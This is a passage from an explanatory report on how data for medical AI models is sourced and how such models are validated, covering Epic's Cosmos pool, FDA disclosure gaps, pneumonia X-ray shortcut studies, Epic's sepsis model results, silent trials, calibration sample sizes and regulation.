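| Hispanic | 15.6% | 18.7% |

The share of Black patients is almost exactly the same as in the population, while people aged 75 and over are twice as common. Older people see doctors more often, and the pool may also include patients who have since died. The shortfall among Asian Americans is harder to explain, but it may reflect which hospitals use Epic.

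The comparison leaves out anyone whose details are missing. Race is missing for 14.7% of patients, and a score for neighbourhood disadvantage is missing for 53%. If those patients are mostly poor, the pool matches the country less well than it appears to in the table. The table also compares one characteristic at a time, so a pool could have the right shares of older people and Hispanic people but very few older Hispanic people.

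Sellers don't always publish this much. Truveta's website has a summary of a paper by its staff, *From fragmented records to living evidence* (Burkhardt, Blach and colleagues, 2026). The summary describes Truveta's more than 130 million patients as representing diverse regions, care settings and populations, but doesn't compare them with the census. A buyer can ask for a table like the one for Cosmos, and should then compare the pool with the patients its customers treat, who may not resemble the country as a whole. Ruth's town, for example, is probably older than average and a long way from a hospital.

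### What device makers disclose

A hospital that buys a finished model usually has to rely on what the maker discloses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, publishes a summary of each one. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) covered the summaries of 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not give their age.

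Reporting seems to be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and sex in 43.5%. Different teams made the two counts, so part of the rise may come from how they read the documents. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used one method throughout and found that makers had checked for differences between groups in 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. Together these audits cover under two-thirds of the 1,357 devices in a newer count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

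A maker may have collected a figure, and the FDA may have seen it, even if the public summary leaves it out. Makers tend to describe the patients on whom they tested a device, who may differ from those on whom they trained it. According to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*, the FDA summaries described the training data for only 41.7% of the dementia devices in one review.

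Even with full disclosure, the studies would often be too small to show how well a device works for a minority group. Fewer than half of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300 patients. In a study of 300 patients where 20% are ill and one in ten of those belongs to a particular minority group, only six ill patients come from that group. If the device finds the disease in five of them, its measured sensitivity for the group is 83%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

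### The case for very large pools

Some researchers hope that enough records will solve most of these problems. The best evidence comes from models trained on Cosmos. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the coded histories of 118 million patients from 310 health systems. Given a patient's history, the model generates many possible futures and estimates the risk of a stroke, for example, as the share of futures that include one. On 78 tasks it generally matched or beat models built for each task, although it did worse at predicting complications in people with high cholesterol. Larger versions did better, and performance on most tasks was still improving at the largest size.

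*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor built from the records of 191 million people, including 49 million children. Its AUC for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the earlier model and 0.719 for a model built for that task. It predicted new asthma about as well in children (0.742 to 0.785) as in adults (0.769).

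More data helps in two ways. First, a larger pool includes more patients with rare diseases. If one person in 5,000 has scleroderma, a hospital with 100,000 patients has about 20 patients with it, while a pool of 118 million has more than 23,000. Second, long, detailed histories include more of what doctors reacted to, which makes it more plausible that the last two terms in the formula cancel.

But that formula doesn't include the number of patients. In the X-ray example, a model that knows only age would learn 43% from 420 patients. With 420 million patients chosen in the same way, it would learn the same wrong figure more precisely.

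Researchers also filter very large pools. Cosmos had over 300 million patients when Waxler and colleagues built their model, and they used 118 million. They kept only people with at least two face-to-face visits within two years. This rule makes sense because someone who gets most of their care elsewhere can look healthy when their records are missing, but it also removes people who seldom see a doctor. They also required patients to be at least 18 on 1 January 2012. Taken literally, this excludes everyone born after 1 January 1994, so the model's data on 20-year-olds would all come from before 2015.

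The researchers tested the model on other patients from the same filtered pool, so the results can't show how well it works for people the filters removed. They did not examine results for particular groups. The 2026 team compared age groups. The AUC for sickle cell crises was 0.820 to 0.847 in children, against 0.915 in adults, and the AUC for hospital readmission was lowest in newborns, at 0.718. These gaps remained even with 49 million children in the pool, though some of the gaps may exist because the outcome is harder to predict in children.

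Pooled hospital records can miss deaths, because hospitals reliably record those on their own wards but may never learn that a patient died at home. Nagarathnam and colleagues mark the time after a patient's last visit as a period with no recorded events, without assuming that the patient is alive. This is a fair way to represent the gap, but the model still learns to predict recorded deaths, so it could underestimate the risk for people who tend to die at home.

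Most of the people who wrote both papers work for Epic, which has an interest in Cosmos being useful. They still say that the model needs checking and calibration where hospitals will use it, and in clinically important groups of patients. The evidence supports buying from a large pool rather than one hospital if the price is similar, but it doesn't support skipping the comparison with the clinic's own patients.

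### What a developer can do about it

The easiest remedy is to drop filters that the model doesn't need. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend this and publishing the number of patients in each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. A pneumonia model needs an X-ray, a report and an outcome, but probably not six years of history.

**Reweighting** makes some patients count more than others in training. Suppose rural people are 5% of a dataset of 1,000 patients but 20% of the people the model will serve. The developer can count each of the 50 rural patients as four people and each of the other 950 as 0.84. The weighted data then have the right mix, but they are only about as precise as data from 680 unweighted patients. That figure comes from the usual formula, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

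Reweighting can't make up for patients who are missing entirely, such as children in a dataset that has none. It also works only if the rural patients in the data resemble those outside it. The rural people who travelled to the city were probably sicker than those who stayed home, as Ruth was, so giving them four times the weight makes the model more confident about the wrong people. Chang and colleagues make the same point about testing. Reweighting works best when nothing unrecorded affects who gets tested, which is hard to guarantee. Training only on tested patients may discard most of the data, and the model would then apply only to tested patients. Removing race from the model's inputs fails if other inputs correlate with race.

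Reweighting is more dependable when two places differ only in how common the disease is. The developer can then correct the model's predictions without retraining it. At the referral hospital, a flagged patient has a 67% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 2 to 1. The odds before testing are 0.25 at the hospital (200 to 800) and 0.0204 at the clinic (20 to 980), which is 12.25 times lower. Dividing 2 by 12.25 gives a flagged clinic patient odds of 0.163, or a 14% chance, as in the table. The correction requires a good estimate of how common pneumonia is among the clinic's patients.

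**Buying a targeted sample** adds people who are missing. Suppose the developer wants 200 pneumonia cases from small clinics, where 2% of patients with a cough have pneumonia. Buying records for every patient with a cough until it had 200 cases would take about 10,000 records and cost $1.1 million at the $110 a record used earlier. The developer could instead buy the 200 cases and a random 800 of the 9,800 other patients for $110,000, and count each of the 800 as 12.25 people. These weights are reliable because the developer chose the sampling rates. Nagarathnam and colleagues did something similar when they tested their model, including extra patients who had the outcome and then weighting the results back to the true rate. A seller who understands why the developer wants the 200 cases will probably charge more for them.

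The harder problem is that small clinics may never have X-rayed most of these patients, so nobody knows which of them had pneumonia. The developer would have to pay for X-rays of a random sample of people with a cough, including those a doctor would normally send home. This is slow, requires consent and exposes some healthy people to a little radiation, but it is the only remedy here that provides direct evidence about people doctors don't test.

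**Local retraining** adjusts the model with records from the place that will use it, which suits a large hospital much better than Ruth's clinic. If the clinic sees 1,000 people with a cough each year and 2% have pneumonia, it has 20 cases a year. Those are enough to estimate the local rate at between 1.2% and 3.1%, which helps with correcting the odds, but far too few to teach a model what pneumonia looks like in scarred lungs. A model retrained on so few patients may also memorise some of them. The clinic's records are missing patients too, since they include only people who came in.

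Regulation can add a delay. The FDA lets makers submit a plan for specified updates to a device and get it approved in advance, but Almarie and colleagues found such a plan for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. A maker without one may need new FDA permission before it sells a retrained version.

If the developer can't get data on the missing patients, it can limit the model's stated use to adults whom a hospital doctor has sent for a chest X-ray. The developer would then lose the clinic as a customer, and the clinic would have to keep deciding without the model which patients to send to the city.

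## Testing the model where it will be used

Even after documenting its records and comparing its patients with the clinic's, a developer needs external validation to find out whether the pneumonia model will work there. External validation means testing the model on patients from places or times that played no part in building it.

### Ranking patients and estimating risk

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, and the AUC measures it. Suppose three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.4 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

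Calibration is how well the scores match the actual risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill. Halving all five scores above would change neither their order nor the AUC, but a hospital that sends an alert at 0.5 would go from finding two of the three ill patients to finding none.

Sellers often hold back part of a dataset for testing. That test can expose a model that has only memorised its training patients. But the held-back patients went to the same hospitals as the training patients, where staff used the same machines and coded records in the same way, so a model that relies on some peculiarity of those hospitals can still pass.

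### X-ray models that learned the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that scored patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A model could also identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

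To test whether this explained the drop, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model did better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is imprecise, but the experiment is good evidence that the pooled data caused the drop. A buyer who pools records from a referral hospital and a screening clinic could create the same problem.

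COVID-19 models were an extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled their data in a common way, with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. Their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side changed the predicted odds of COVID-19.

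They also warned that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both the training hospital and the new one. For example, a model can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both sites, the model can use sex as a clue and still pass the test.

More careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a pooled public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

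Newer research models still show signs of shortcuts, though the evidence is less clear. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an older model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on images and reports, they found a much smaller gap, with 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, but MedCLIP was overconfident. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of the five images they checked by eye, three contained a drain that the label had missed. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray, and experiments with it suggest that leading models may use one finding as a clue to another.

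DeGrave and colleagues wanted hospitals to require tools that explain a model's predictions, such as heatmaps of the image areas that influenced it most. Such tools helped them find the shortcuts in their datasets, but heatmaps seem to be of little use for spotting individual mistakes. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that adding heatmap information to the model's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC.

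### The sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the alert level the Michigan team used, the model found 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the other patients. At those rates, in 1,000 hospital stays with 66 sepsis cases, it would catch 22, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms.

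The label was probably part of the problem. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion.

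Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version used a different type of model and different training data, and all four systems had tuned it, so the study can't show which change helped most. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

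### A model that held up

Epic's Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. Patel and colleagues combined seven outside studies covering 542,983 encounters and got an AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own three sites. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, and the lowest came from a group of 500 COVID-19 patients.

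This model may have worked better at other hospitals partly because of the outcome it predicts. Hospitals record deaths and transfers to intensive care in much the same way, whereas sepsis labels depend on the definition used. The index ranked patients well, but most of its alerts were still wrong at one alert level in a large study. At that level, it flagged 24% of the patients who deteriorated, and 14% of its alerts were correct.

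### Failures with other causes

Better training data would not have fixed every disappointing result. Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on the NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. For one of the models, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. But at the alert levels set on NIH data, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases. It still ranked these patients well, so a new alert level could recover much of this loss without retraining.

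Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to send alerts at a score of 14, while another had to send them at 37.

Slow blood tests can also leave a model without a usable score. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the definition before they had a usable score, and the researchers excluded them. The 60% sensitivity therefore corresponds to detecting about 42% of all the sepsis patients there.

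The definition of sepsis also affects the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. For the same scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher partly because 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis.

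Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version at three hospitals near Boston and got very different results depending on what they counted. When they used one score per hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to how doctors and nurses experience the model, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

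In other cases the cause of a difference in performance is unknown. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other.

### A silent trial

Before staff see any alerts, a hospital can run the model on its current patients and hide the output, which researchers call a silent trial or shadow mode. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British team doing the same with software that looks for signs of lung cancer. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global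 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that a project called CANAIRI is drafting some.

1. Fix the version of the model, the patients it will score and the definition of the outcome. In the United States, an ethics board also has to decide whether the software counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.
2. Connect the model to live records and check its inputs. An old data export won't show that blood counts arrive an hour late, or that a new scanner saves images differently.
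3. Have clinicians confirm the outcome in a random sample, including patients whom the model cleared.
4. Count only predictions that came before doctors acted. In Dutta's trial, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team kept only the scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.
5. Report discrimination, calibration and false alarms separately by age, sex, race, ward and machine. In Tuttle's study, one alert level caught 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest patients and 67% in those over 69. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the young patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. (The youngest group had only 54 cases.)
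6. Choose the alert level according to the work it creates.

In Dutta's results, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases at a score of 9, and about 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Over the 168-day trial, it flagged an average of about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, 29 of them with sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each patient, the reviews would take about 42 hours a day. The alert is worthwhile only if catching one case early justifies nearly eight needless reviews. The hospital's clinicians, not the vendor, should make that judgement.

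The trial should also include any rule for muting repeated alerts, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle's team simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones.

### How many patients a trial needs

Rare outcomes require large trials. A simple check on calibration divides the number of cases observed (O) by the number the model expected (E), which should give about 1. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain how to calculate the number of patients needed to estimate this and other measures. If a share φ of n patients has the outcome, the standard error of ln(O/E) is approximately

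√((1 − φ) ÷ (n × φ))

Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients with a cough have pneumonia, and the clinic wants a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.1. This requires a standard error of 0.051, so the clinic needs 0.98 ÷ (0.02 × 0.051²), or 18,839 patients, of whom 377 would have pneumonia. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* gives the same figure for a surgical model and an outcome that affects 2% of patients.

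A clinic that sees 1,000 people with a cough each year would need 19 years to collect 18,839 patients, and it would need that many in every subgroup it wanted to check this precisely. If it accepted an interval from 0.8 to 1.25, it would need about 3,800 patients, which four similar clinics could supply in a year. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) gives an older rule of thumb of at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more, which would mean 5,000 to 10,000 patients.

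A small trial can still catch a gross failure. If the model really finds 80% of cases, it has about a 0.3% chance of finding ten or fewer of the 20 cases the clinic sees in a year, so the clinic would have good reason to stop if that happened.

### Monitoring and stopping

Once staff act on the alerts, the model's measured accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 40 of every 100 flagged patients would get worse without help, and early treatment prevents this in 20 of those 40. Only 20 of the 100 will be recorded as getting worse, so the model's measured precision will be 20% instead of 40% because its alerts led to effective treatment.

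The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can turn a patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although sepsis rates did not rise at the four sites.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends randomising the use of alerts where possible to learn whether they help patients. Otherwise, a hospital can introduce them on one ward at a time and compare wards. Meanwhile, it can track measures that treatment affects less, such as missing inputs, the spread of scores and the number of alerts per day. Clinicians should also review a random sample of patients whom the model did not flag.

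The hospital should decide before launch when to switch the model off and who may do it. Reasonable conditions would be:

- The vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes its scanners or record software, and nobody has repeated the silent trial.
- An important input goes missing for more than an agreed share of patients.
- Reviewers find more missed cases among unflagged patients than the agreed limit.
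- Sensitivity in any group falls below its limit and a new alert level does not fix it.
- Staff dismiss nearly every alert.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Why outsiders struggle to check

The Michigan team did not need Epic's training data to find that the model performed poorly at their hospital. Explaining why was harder, because the explanation depended on how Epic had defined sepsis. Dutta and colleagues note that full details of how Epic developed the second version are available to its customers. A researcher at a hospital that uses other software may not be able to get them.

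Licensed data can also make a model's test results hard to verify. Alberto and colleagues describe a model for inflammatory bowel disease that its developers built from US veterans' records, which outsiders can't use. Another team tested it on records licensed from Optum and couldn't share those either. Anyone who wants to verify that test has to buy a licence, and an exclusive contract like the one between Tempus and Pathos can prevent even that.

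Manufacturers produce much of the published evidence on medical AI. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 marketed devices that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and only 38% of the 131 published studies were independent of the manufacturer. Only 27% of the studies gave the software version, so a hospital often can't tell whether a study tested the version it is buying.

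A data licence that lets a regulator rerun the analysis can also let named outside reviewers rerun it. A hospital's contract for the model should let the hospital publish its own test results without the vendor's approval.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, software that analyses X-rays is a medical device. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are similar to one already on sale, a route that seldom requires a study of patient outcomes. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends keeping test data independent of training data, reporting results for relevant patient groups and planning how to monitor the device after sale. Such recommendations are not binding, and makers should check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

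In December 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on using real-world evidence, which comes from records of ordinary care, to support decisions about devices. The agency considers whether the data are relevant and reliable, and said it would not always require identifiable data on each patient. This makes licensed records easier to use in an application, but FDA reviewers may be less able to recheck the analysis.

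The FDA is also looking for ways to test AI that writes whole radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month contract under which several language models will grade reports from about a million exams, and radiologists will review the cases where the models disagree most. A typical study with human readers covers only a few hundred cases. But if all the models make the same grading mistake, a radiologist might never see the case.

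A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support tools from FDA device review if clinicians can independently review the basis for their recommendations. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must assess most diagnostic software, and makers must supply clinical evidence and keep collecting it after sale. The AI Act adds duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Hospitals will also have to monitor high-risk systems and suspend any that appear dangerous. Like the Act's rules on training data, these duties may start later than August 2027. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices, so hospitals and makers should check the current text.

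### Evidence of harm to patients

There is little direct evidence of how often medical AI harms patients. Lin and colleagues audited the FDA's public summaries of 691 devices and counted the problems reported after sale. They found 489 reports about 36 of the devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A report doesn't prove that the software caused the injury, but the low total isn't very reassuring, because only three of the 691 summaries included any results on patient outcomes.

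Harm from a wrong prediction is also hard to notice. A patient whose sepsis alert never appeared looks like any other patient whose doctors found the sepsis late. The first Epic model missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan, but that harmed patients only if staff would have acted sooner with an alert, or relied on the absence of one. The 2026 test of the new version was not designed to measure deaths. False alarms can do harm too, and Patel and colleagues list unnecessary tests, antibiotics and transfers to intensive care among the possible results.

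Even for the well-documented algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for health, researchers measured who qualified for extra help but not whose health got worse without it.

Hospitals could improve this evidence with little extra work. When staff review a late diagnosis or an unexpected death, they could record whether a model had scored the patient, what the score was and whether anyone saw it.
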